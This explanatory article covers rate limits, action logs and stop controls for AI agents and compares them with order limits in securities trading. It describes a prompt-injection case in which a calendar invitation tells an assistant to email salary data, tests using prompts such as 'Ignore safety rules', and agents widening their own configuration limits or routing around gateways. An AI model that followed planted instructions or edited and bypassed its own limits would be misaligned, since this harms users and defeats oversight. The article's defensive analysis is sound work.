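# Rate limits and action logs for autonomous AI agents: overrides, tampering and access to the records

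## What rate limits and action logs do, and how they fail

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies and private users run agents to write code, answer email, book travel and move money. Agents can act faster than a person can watch, so designers add two safeguards. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take, or how much of something it may use, in a given period, which gives a supervisor time to step in. An action log records what the agent attempted and what the software allowed, blocked and carried out, so that people can work out afterwards what happened.

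How well rate limits and action logs work depends on who controls them. A limit can usually be lifted, often by the organisation that runs the agent, and that organisation often holds the log too. If the agent harms an outsider, the party that would have to pay for the harm may also hold the best evidence of what went wrong.

### From a request to an action

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program the model can call, for instance to search the web, send an email or run a command. In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent's software combines the user's request, the relevant history and a description of each available tool into one text and sends it to the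 model. The model answers with a structured request for a tool, say the weather service. The software runs that tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model only produces text, so its requests must pass through software before they affect the outside world. Designers can add an enforcement point, a component that checks each requested action before the tool runs and either allows or blocks it. Existing controls still need to catch up with autonomous agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of them assume short-lived systems, narrow ones, or a person in the loop.

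### The token bucket

A standard way to write a rate limit is the token bucket, which network engineers use to control internet traffic. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate r until it is full. Each action removes one token. If the bucket is empty, the enforcement point refuses the action or makes it wait.

The number of actions N that can pass in any period t then has a ceiling:

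N ≤ B + rt

The bucket holds at most B tokens when the period begins, at most rt more arrive during it, and every action requires one, so at most B + rt actions can pass. *RFC 2211 Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, states the same bound for data. Networks often count bytes, but the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* also allows one token per packet, and the arithmetic is the same if a token stands for one action by an agent.

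Suppose B is 10, r is 10 a minute, and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice that something is wrong, understand it and stop the agent. Assume too that the bucket starts full, as *RFC 2212 Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997) requires of devices that smooth out traffic. The agent can then complete 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 actions before the supervisor stops it, which is more than most people would expect from a limit of "ten a minute". Reducing B to 1 only lowers the total to 51, whereas keeping B at 10 and halving the reaction time lowers it to 35. The designer can also set the refill rate from the number of actions the operator can tolerate. If that number is 20, the bucket holds 10 and the supervisor needs five minutes, the rate can be at most (20 − 10) / 5, or two a minute.

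If the operator runs 100 agents, each with its own bucket, together they can take 6,000 actions in the same five minutes without any agent breaking its limit. This follows from Wroclawski's rule for combining separate flows, which adds up their rates and bucket sizes to give 1,000 + 1,000 × 5. One bucket shared by all 100 agents would hold the total to 60, but then a single busy agent could use up the tokens that the other 99 need. Wroclawski warns network designers about a similar problem, in which flows that exceed their allowance leave too little capacity for the others in a shared pool.

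### What a count misses

Every action uses one token from the bucket, however harmful it is. Deleting a company's customer database can take one command, so it uses one token, and the agent may have nine left.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its user's computer that can limit the rate of actions and also judge what each one would do. In a test of 14 tool calls covering rate limiting, stored credentials, destructive commands and databases, the gateway gave the expected answer in 13. It blocks the command that deletes a database table by matching the command's wording, regardless of how many actions the agent has taken. But a rule meant to stop a command that wipes the whole disk also blocked the deletion of a temporary folder, because both paths began with the same character. The policy should have left that decision to the user.

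The size of each action matters as well as the number of actions. *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may access, separates a limit on the largest value in one call from a limit on the total, which can be a number of calls or an accumulated amount. An agent that makes payments needs more than one of these limits. A cap of ten payments a minute would still allow a single payment of a million pounds. If each payment is also capped at £500, the bucket above still lets £30,000 leave the account in the supervisor's five minutes.

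The hardest harm to limit comes from combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, and cause harm only when it does one after the other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and compared ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. The only requirement that no family covered more than partially was a limit on what an agent may accumulate and combine over a whole task.

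### Hard limits, soft limits and the places to put them

AgentWall can allow a proposed action, deny it or ask the user. A denial is a hard limit, which blocks the action whatever the agent or its user wants. Asking is a soft limit, which warns or delays but lets a person click through. Soft limits therefore depend on that person's attention. Surapani and colleagues point out that frequent prompts lead people to approve mechanically, and that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves out facts a person would need, such as the recipient, the data involved and the source of the request. Hard limits avoid these problems but stop some legitimate work, so people eventually want a way to lift them.

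Who can lift them depends largely on where they are.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How an action can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Whoever writes the instructions | The model fails to follow them, or other text talks it round |
| The agent's own software | The user or operator; the agent too, if it can write to the settings | The agent changes the setting or uses an unchecked tool |
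| An outside gateway | Whoever administers the gateway, usually the operator | The agent reaches the service by a route around the gateway |
| The receiving service (a bank, an email provider) | The owner of that service | The operator spreads the actions over many accounts |
| Hardware | The manufacturer, or someone with tools and physical access | The harm lies outside what the hardware controls |

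The first row of the table lists the weakest barrier, the text files that often come with agents and describe how the model should behave. Pirch and colleagues explain that these files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so text the model reads later can make it disregard them. The barriers further down the table are stronger, but the component doing the checking has less information about what the user wanted.

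Surapani and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a calendar assistant that a user asks to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted line telling the assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The email service receives a valid login and an outside recipient, and can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. The software that runs the assistant has the user's original request, which was only for a summary, so it can refuse. But if a helper agent calls the email tool directly, the call bypasses that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layering several checks. A hardware limit has the least context of all. For example, an enforced speed limit on a robot applies whether the robot is carrying a cup or a knife.

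### What "hard-wired" can mean for software

No limit in code is absolutely fixed, because someone can rewrite the software. A useful meaning of "hard-wired" is that the agent cannot edit the limit. In a stricter sense, the operator cannot edit it either, for instance because only the developer can change the code or because the limit belongs to the receiving service. The term is therefore of little use unless the writer specifies who cannot change the limit.

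Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, measured the difference this makes in Dispach, a system that gives every agent a tool for changing its own configuration, including the settings for where it may write files and who may contact it. They made ordinary requests. In one, the owner asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, without mentioning any setting. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna opened the agent to other machines on the network in five of six tries. With no defence in place, the model saved a wider limit in 25 of 72 cases across all the requests that could lead it to do so.

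Instructions helped only in part. A prohibition that named the protected settings worked for every request that used those names (0 of 36, against 17 of 36 without it) but didn't help with requests that described a goal (10 of 36, against 8). A prohibition that described the forbidden effects had the opposite pattern. Hossain and Mahmud then added a check to the configuration tool that refuses to save certain changes. Across 167 cases, two models attempted a forbidden change in 65 and saved none. The samples are small and many cases repeat the same few requests, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the absence of saved changes doesn't depend on sample size because the code blocks them.

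The check blocks the change even when the owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message has reached the agent. An owner who wants a wider limit edits the file by hand. This is an override, a permitted way for someone with authority to lift a limit.

A bypass reaches the same effect by a path the limit does not cover. For example, an agent that has hit its cap on the email tool might send its messages through a form on a website, leaving the cap intact. Tampering is an unauthorised change to a limit, a sensor or a log. One act can be both a bypass and tampering. Hossain and Mahmud concede that an agent with access to a command line can rewrite Dispach's configuration file directly, which avoids the check in the tool and also alters the limit without permission. Preventing tampering requires protecting limits, sensors and logs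 from unauthorised changes, and detecting when that protection has failed. Stronger protection of the limit does not stop a bypass, so the designer has to find the other route and cover it. For an override, the main questions are who has the authority to use it and whether its use is recorded.

### What goes into the log

A useful log entry holds much more than a tool's name and a time. Surapani and colleagues list the task the person set, the chain of authority behind the action, the inputs and outputs, the enforcement point's decision and the rule that produced it. In the calendar example, the entry for the blocked email would show that the user had granted only read permission and that the request came from an outside invitation.

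The timing of log entries also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for agent software, requires any action with side effects to be logged before the tool starts, and the result before the user sees it. Otherwise, a crash partway through a payment could leave the money spent with no record in the log.

A log should include refused attempts because a safeguard can't be judged without them. Hossain and Mahmud showed agents six hostile web pages in three runs, and no harmful action went through. But they also counted no attempts, so the safeguard had never come into play. Refusals also matter to someone investigating harm. If an agent hit a limit forty times before it found a way around, each refusal was a warning to its operator.

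Log entries should come from what the software observed, never from the model's account. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's tests, the model's reply was the opposite of what the file showed.

### Four properties of a log

Integrity means that no one has changed an entry since the software wrote it. Engineers can make changes detectable with hash chains, which tie each entry mathematically to the one before, and with independent checkpoints held by outsiders. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that someone can still alter it but not without leaving a trace. A tamper-resistant log is hard to alter in the first place. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends a log that accepts only additions and sits on a different machine from the agent. This keeps the agent away from its own record but does less against the operator, who may well run the other machine.

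A log is complete if it records everything that happened. Completeness is harder to establish than integrity, because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect. If an agent bypasses the gateway to reach a service, the gateway's log can be intact and still lack that action. Entries can also fail to identify the person responsible. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

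Retention is how long the operator keeps the log. If the operator erases it after 30 days, even a complete record is useless to someone who discovers the harm on day 60. However, there is a good reason to erase logs: a full one may contain private messages, personal data and the user's whole request, which makes it a target for theft. Surapani and colleagues treat the conflict between completeness and privacy as inherent in the design.

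The custodian, whoever physically holds the log, can decide who may read it and in what form. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform that Surapani and colleagues examined, the provider manages the log and is its only custodian. When one organisation's agent passes work to another's, each organisation may hold only part of the record, with no way to combine the parts.

### Who wants what from the log

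The developer (the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) built the agent or its model. Its engineers want detailed logs to find faults, but its lawyers may be wary of records that document those faults or reveal how the product works.

The operator, which the Act calls the "deployer", is the person or organisation that runs the agent. It wants the log to catch mistakes and to show that it followed the rules. If someone claims damages, the same entries could show that the operator set the rate limit too high, or that an employee lifted the limit on the day of the incident.

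An affected party is someone who does not run the agent but is involved in or harmed by its actions, such as a bank customer whose payment went astray or the owner of a computer the agent broke into. Affected parties want the log entries about their own case, in language they can follow, including the refusals and overrides that came before the harm, but they usually have no copy. An investigator or public authority wants the complete, unaltered logs from every organisation involved, with synchronised timestamps. That may be far more than the customer needs, and more than other people named in the logs would like to share.

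Surapani and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest what an agent did, and that this depends more on the log than on the limit. In their calendar example, the user reviews the blocked email, has access to the system and sees the refusal on a screen. A stranger harmed by the agent has no such access and has to ask the log's custodian for the record.

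## Speed limits and stop commands on today's AI agents

A hard limit is simple to test on robots because their speed is easy to measure. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to robots through software that checks each command before the robot receives it. For the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, it set limits of 1.0 metre per second for speed and 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second for turning.

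### A speed limit for robots

At each step, the model receives a description of what the robot senses, then proposes a command. ROSClaw's validator compares the command with the limits and allows or blocks it. If it blocks the command, it returns a reason so that the model can plan again. The software logs the attempt before it passes on or blocks the command. Each entry contains the time, what the model observed, the proposed command, the decision, the reason and, for an allowed command, the outcome.

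A robot usually accepts movement instructions in several ways, so checking only one leaves the others open. ROSClaw therefore also has a list of permitted commands. On the TurtleBot3, the model may set a speed, name a destination or read the sensors, but it can't change the robot's settings. The speed limit doesn't fully apply when the model names a destination, because the robot's own navigation software sets the speed on the way there and the validator can only control and log the request. A separate emergency stop halts the robot whatever the model does.

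Cardenas and colleagues wrote ten prompts meant to provoke violations, such as "Ignore safety rules", and ran each one ten times with each of four models, for a total of 100 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with at least one blocked command | Average blocked commands per run | Median speed requested in runs that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
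| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

The validator blocked every command that broke the limits, so a log of completed actions alone would have shown no violations for any of the four models. The refused attempts show that Llama 4 ran into the limits almost five times as often as GPT-5.2. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be. In smaller trials on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, the models ranked in the same order, with rates from 12% to 54%, and the validator again blocked every attempt.

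The perfect score may overstate compliance, because Cardenas and colleagues counted violations from the validator's own decisions and would not have counted any that the validator missed. The limits also cover little besides speed. A robot moving at a permitted 0.9 metres per second can still hit someone, so ROSClaw has an optional rule that blocks forward movement within 35 centimetres of an obstacle.

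The researchers also tested whether it helps to tell the model its limits. They ran GPT-5.2 in ROSClaw and in ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and enforced the same limits whether or not the model was told them. The share of runs in which the model tried to exceed a limit and was blocked fell from 12% to 9% in ROSClaw and from 22% to 14% in ROSA when the text it read included the limits. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that visible limits affect behaviour. They may well be right, but with 100 runs in each condition, chance could account for either difference.

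ROSClaw capped the robot's speed but not the number of times a model could try to exceed the cap, so a model could send the same command again after a refusal. In runs with at least one blocked command, GPT-5.2 averaged two and Llama 4 almost three, calculated by dividing the averages in the table by the share of runs with a block. On tasks with no hostile prompt, loops of reissued commands made up 19% of all failures, ranging from 4% of Claude's to 31% of Llama 4's.

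A robot that stands still while repeatedly refusing a command does no harm, so the direct consequence here was unfinished tasks. But ROSClaw had no rule for handling repeated refusals. Cardenas and colleagues plan to add a maximum number of retries, after which the software would switch to a fallback or trigger the emergency stop.

### Stop commands that leave actions running

A rate limit gives a supervisor time to intervene, but that helps only if the intervention works. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether intervening worked in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but Khan has made the test programs available for others to run.

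The frameworks offer three ways to stop an agent. An approval gate pauses it until a person approves or rejects an action, cancellation ends the run, and a timeout ends it after a set period. Khan's tests assume that a supervisor expects no action covered by these controls to take effect during the pause or after a rejection, cancellation or timeout. The first set of tests used short scripted programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

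Five of the six frameworks have an approval gate before an action, and all five gates failed. The gate paused one branch of the agent's work while another action, started in the same step, went ahead. If the person then rejected the plan, it was too late to stop that action. The sixth framework only provides for review after the tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

Cancellation failed in some form in all six frameworks, and an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Timeouts failed in some form in four, though two of those have no built-in timeout, so Khan had to set the deadline from outside. One framework does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt, which shows that developers can avoid at least some of these faults.

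A quicker supervisor would not have fixed the approval gates, because the second action finishes within the step that triggers the pause, before the person can answer. In one demonstration, a web request arrived about half a second before the scripted rejection. The cancellation and timeout failures are more limited, and Khan puts the damage at one action already under way. In the previous section's token bucket example, a supervisor who stopped the agent after 60 actions might therefore see a 61st.

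Whether these are faults is debatable. Frameworks run independent actions in parallel to save time, and Khan accepts that no vendor formally promised that a pause would stop everything. The argument is about what operators reasonably assume. Someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" expects the refund to wait, and is not thinking about how the framework schedules its work.

### How often an action escapes

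Khan next tested four live models on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tended to expose the problem. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The framework let the action through whenever a model requested the risky combination of actions, so the differences between models came from how they planned their work, and only careful planning by the model prevented the problem.

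On ordinary tasks, the models' plans mostly avoided the problem. Khan looked at τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers in which agents handle customer service for shops and airlines. In 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval, the two models tested never added a harmless lookup, the combination behind the 215 failures. Khan calls the gap latent, meaning that it exists but the models' habits rarely expose it.

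That finding has limits too, since GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches on the same benchmark. Khan also gave it five jobs that each call for two such actions, for example publishing a change and announcing it, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The risk seems to depend heavily on the job. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, mostly actions that ran twice and problems with several approvals pending at once, but none described an action going ahead while the user was still deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, so the absence of reports is weak evidence either way.

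### An outside gate, and its condition

Khan argues that when one of several parallel actions needs approval, a framework has only a few options. It can make the other actions wait, which is slower, let them run, as the tested frameworks do, or send every action through a check that holds it until the person decides. Developers could build this check into their frameworks, but Khan made it a separate program, SoundGate, so that operators can use it with any framework without waiting for its developers to fix the problem.

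Each tool must get permission from SoundGate immediately before it acts. The gate holds actions that await approval and refuses any that a person has rejected, that belong to a cancelled run or that have already happened. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action went through that should have been stopped. On τ-bench, the gate added about a millisecond to each action that changed something and refused no legitimate actions. Khan designed and tested SoundGate, so an independent trial would be very useful.

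These results hold only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts unchecked and nobody sees an error. Any gateway can be bypassed this way. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time it tries to make an outside connection. Blocking the network does not cover actions that go through shared files or other programs on the same machine, so those need their own restrictions. The gate also can't check whether an approval was wise, and the operator has to make sure that it came from the right person.

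### Rate limits in commercial products

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, added rate limits to its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, in August 2026. Agents on the platform reach their tools and models through a gateway, where the operator can cap each user's requests, open connections and the amount of text that models process. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) explains that one measure is not enough because an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests, while one that reasons at length makes few requests but processes a lot of text.

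Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a public preview, uses token buckets for rate limiting. In the toolkit's tutorial, *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, each agent gets a bucket whose size depends on how much the operator trusts it. A new, untrusted agent's bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at five a second, while a standard agent's holds 40 and refills at 20 a second.

These defaults are far too high for human supervision. If a supervisor needs five minutes to react, the untrusted agent can take 10 + 5 × 300 = 1,510 actions in that time, and the standard agent can take 6,040. An example in AWS's *Rate limit metrics* allows each caller 300 requests a minute, or about 1,500 in five minutes. Limits like these protect servers and budgets, but operators need to set much lower ones if they want a person to be able to intervene.

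GitHub, the code-hosting platform, is stricter with some actions. Its Agentic Workflows let agents respond to events in a software project, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes fixed waits of ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow launches, which users cannot switch off. By default, a workflow may also assign only one agent. Otherwise, it could start three agents, each of which could start three more.

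One limit can keep another from ever taking effect. Microsoft's tutorial combines the bucket with a detector that blocks an unusually busy agent until an operator resets it. The detector divides the agent's call rate over the last minute by an expected rate of ten a second, raises the result if the agent tries to use privileges above its own, and blocks the agent at a score of 10. In the tutorial's combined example, however, the bucket refuses excess calls before the detector counts them. A standard agent can get at most 40 + 20 × 60 = 1,240 calls past the bucket in a minute, or about 21 a second, which gives a score of about 2. By Microsoft's formula, the detector would never block such an agent for speed alone. The example does terminate an agent that exceeds its rate limit after more than ten refused requests, a rule that ROSClaw lacked.

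### Limits that depend on history

AWS's temporal policies are rules that depend on what an agent has already done. They are meant to address the gap that Surapani and colleagues found in limits covering a whole task. A policy can add up an agent's purchases and block the next one once the total reaches the budget, even if each purchase is small. It can also require the account number in a transfer to match the one returned by an earlier lookup.

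The rules apply only within a single session, and the customer's own software assigns the AWS session number. Each new session starts with an empty history, so an agent with a budget of £500 per session could spend more than £500 in a day across several sessions.

This kind of limit depends on a reliable log, because anyone who can delete past purchases from the log can make room for new ones. AWS has published the policy language, Dogwood, and a program that runs it, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the program is only for exploring and testing. A company running its own version in production would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

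AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't work out which limit applies. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps customers' systems running during an outage, but it removes the cap when something has already gone wrong. AWS tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. By contrast, AWS's *Temporal policies* says that those policies deny any request that no rule permits. Customers can also run them in a trial mode that logs what the policy would have done but blocks nothing.

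### Who can change the limits, and who would know

| Product | Who can change a limit | Record of refusals | Record of changed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock AgentCore | The customer's administrators, up to a ceiling set by AWS | Counts by default; individual calls only if the customer turns logging on | Probably, under a general rule that covers all changes to the gateway |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Whoever controls the operator's code | Counts for each agent, and a history of terminated agents | None described |
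| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Whoever can edit the workflow file; only GitHub for the fixed waits | Logs of cancelled runs | None described, though edits to the file normally appear in its version history |

AWS's ceiling is the clearest case of a limit that the operator can't lift alone. The gateway applies the lower of the customer's limit and AWS's own. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS will raise some quotas on request but never raises others. Below the ceiling, administrators can set any value, including zero, which blocks a caller completely. A change can take 30 seconds to take effect, so if an administrator uses zero as an emergency stop on a caller with 300 requests a minute, another 150 requests may still go through.

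AWS also has the most developed record of who changed what. *Log Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway API calls with CloudTrail* states that AWS's audit service captures every call to the gateway, including who made it and when. That should include changes to rate limits, but the list of recorded operations in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*, as it stood in June 2026, predates the feature and doesn't mention them. AWS keeps this history for 90 days, and customers who want it longer have to arrange their own storage.

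The audit service does not record the agent's own calls by default, and turning that on costs extra. Even then, it removes the contents of requests and responses, according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. AWS offers separate gateway logs, but only once the customer has created AWS storage for them. A customer who keeps the default settings may therefore know which employee changed the gateway last month but have no detailed record of what the agent did through it, and an affected party would need both pieces of information.

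When an agent is terminated, Microsoft's toolkit records the time, the reason and the agent's identity. The reason can be "manual", meaning that a person terminated the agent, but the record has no dedicated field for that person's name. Operators can override the controls by refilling an agent's bucket early, resetting the detector or moving the agent to a more trusted level, which gives it a larger, full bucket. The tutorial describes no log entry for refills or resets, though the toolkit does offer hash-chained audit trails for terminations and rate-limit events.

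GitHub gives the agent permission only to read the project, and a separate step checks and limits anything it tries to write, so the agent cannot widen its own limits by editing a file, as agents could in Dispach. A project can also cap how often each user may start a workflow, for instance at five times an hour. By default the cap exempts administrators, maintainers and everyone else with write access, so many of the people who could edit the limit are already exempt from it. A project can remove the exemption with one setting.

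All of this comes from the makers' own descriptions, none of which includes a test of whether the limits hold. AWS claims that an agent "cannot reason around" a temporal policy because the check runs outside the agent's code. The results from ROSClaw and SoundGate support putting the check there, but they come from other systems and apply only to actions that pass through the check. Khan left hosted cloud platforms out of the study because outsiders can't install and examine them. A customer can send AgentCore too many requests and count the refusals, but can't switch off AWS's rate-limit service to see what gets through when it fails.

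## Order limits in securities trading

Securities regulators can demand a trading firm's records after an accident and publish what they find, so the public knows much more about how automatic limits fail in trading than on commercial agent platforms. Like agents, trading programs act faster than anyone can review their actions. American and European law requires firms to check the programs' orders automatically before they reach the market.

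### Limits under the broker's control

Investors normally trade on a stock exchange through a broker that is a member of it. Some brokers let a client's computers send orders under the broker's name, which is quick but makes the broker answerable for orders that none of its staff has seen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, addressed this in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after the "flash crash", in which computer trading briefly drove the Dow Jones share index down more than 1,000 points. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give customers access.

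The broker must set advance limits on the total credit or capital that each customer, and the broker itself, may put at risk, and must block orders that would exceed them. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. These checks apply to single orders and to the flow over a short period. The rule therefore limits both the size of each action and the running total, which a simple token bucket does not.

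The rule puts these limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client cannot raise its own cap. SEC staff explained the one exception in 2014 guidance. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand over certain regulatory checks by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. A client trading for its own account would have a reason to loosen the checks.

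When a broker trades with its own money, however, exclusive control means the firm polices itself. To address this, the rule requires a review at least once a year and a signed certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to a trading venue. The message cap is a rate limit that counts cancellations as well as new orders, so a badly designed cap could stop a firm from cancelling mistaken orders. A separate throttle counts how often an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a set number of repeats, the trading system switches off, and only a designated employee may switch it on again.

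The regulation also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The function does not reverse completed trades, much as Khan's cancelled agents could still finish an action already under way.

European firms may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Firms must also record every material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders for five years. Of the three agent products in the previous section, only Amazon's came close to this kind of record.

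### Knight Capital and the limit that blocked nothing

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's accident of 1 August 2012 to software that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg without a working way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

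In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's "on" switch. A technician did not copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Any order marked for the new function would now start Power Peg on that server.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

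When the market opened at 9.30, the router began to process 212 customer orders with the faulty code. Over the next 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

Knight did have limits. One capped the price of an order, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the opening for the day's first auction. Another set a maximum of $2 million for the account in which the unexplained shares piled up, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (that is, without owning them) another $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the account's maximum. If the positions grew at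 an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen displayed positions but no limits, so they had to remember the limits themselves. The screen raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the growing positions had come from.

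Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders, partly because it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and orders on those servers then started Power Peg too.

Knight lost more than $460 million. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

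Knight had no limit between its router and the market that could have stopped these orders, so there was none for anyone to override, bypass or tamper with. The firm knew how to build one, since a single trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when losses passed a set level. Compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule. But they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, so their review could not have revealed missing ones. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that the controls complied.

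### Goldman Sachs and the blocks that staff lifted

Goldman Sachs had the rate limit that Knight lacked. On 20 August 2013 it worked, and an employee switched it off.

The bank ran a matching engine that paired customers' orders for stock options with its own offers. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the SEC's order, explains that these offers were conditional and should have stayed inside the engine until a customer's order matched them. A configuration error turned them into live orders and priced each one at $1. According to the National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015), the employee who did the configuration did not fully understand how orders flowed through the new system, and nobody adequately reviewed the work.

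Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. Two automatic checks might have stopped them. The first compared order prices with an acceptable range, but the SEC (2015) found that the bank used a much wider range before the opening than during the day. A range similar to the daytime one would have caught thousands of the orders.

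The other check was a circuit breaker, which blocked outgoing order messages when their rate passed a set level. It tripped several times, and an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without informing Mission Control. The employee may therefore have mistaken a burst of orders for a fault in the breaker.

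Whether this was an override or tampering depends on who had authority, and the employee got that wrong. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports the SEC's finding that he believed he had the authority, and that no one objected. He had not obtained approval from the option traders. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the breakers and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand it. By the strict definition it was tampering, but he acted in good faith and used a control that the bank had given him access to. A system that required a second person's approval before releasing the block would have made his mistaken belief harmless, whereas a written policy could do so only if he knew it.

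Goldman stopped creating the orders before the opening and began to cancel those it had sent, but it was too late for many of them. Within minutes of the opening, exchanges had executed trades in about 1.5 million options contracts, covering 150 million shares. The average order must therefore have been for at least 90 contracts, or about 9,000 shares, but the breaker counted each order as one message.

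Goldman could have lost up to $500 million, but it lost about $38 million because options exchanges have rules for cancelling or repricing clearly erroneous trades. It paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC also criticised how Goldman managed its cap on total capital, though this did not contribute to the accident. Goldman recalculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the cap, and for several months left some business units out of the calculation.

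The National Law Review's account doubts that the SEC's standard was fair. It argues that Goldman had policies which a few employees failed to follow, and that regulators tend to judge a control unreasonable once it has failed in public. Because Goldman settled, nobody heard its defence. The argument is somewhat persuasive about the configuration error, which any firm might make, but less so about the circuit breaker, because the people who operated it did not understand when they were allowed to lift it.

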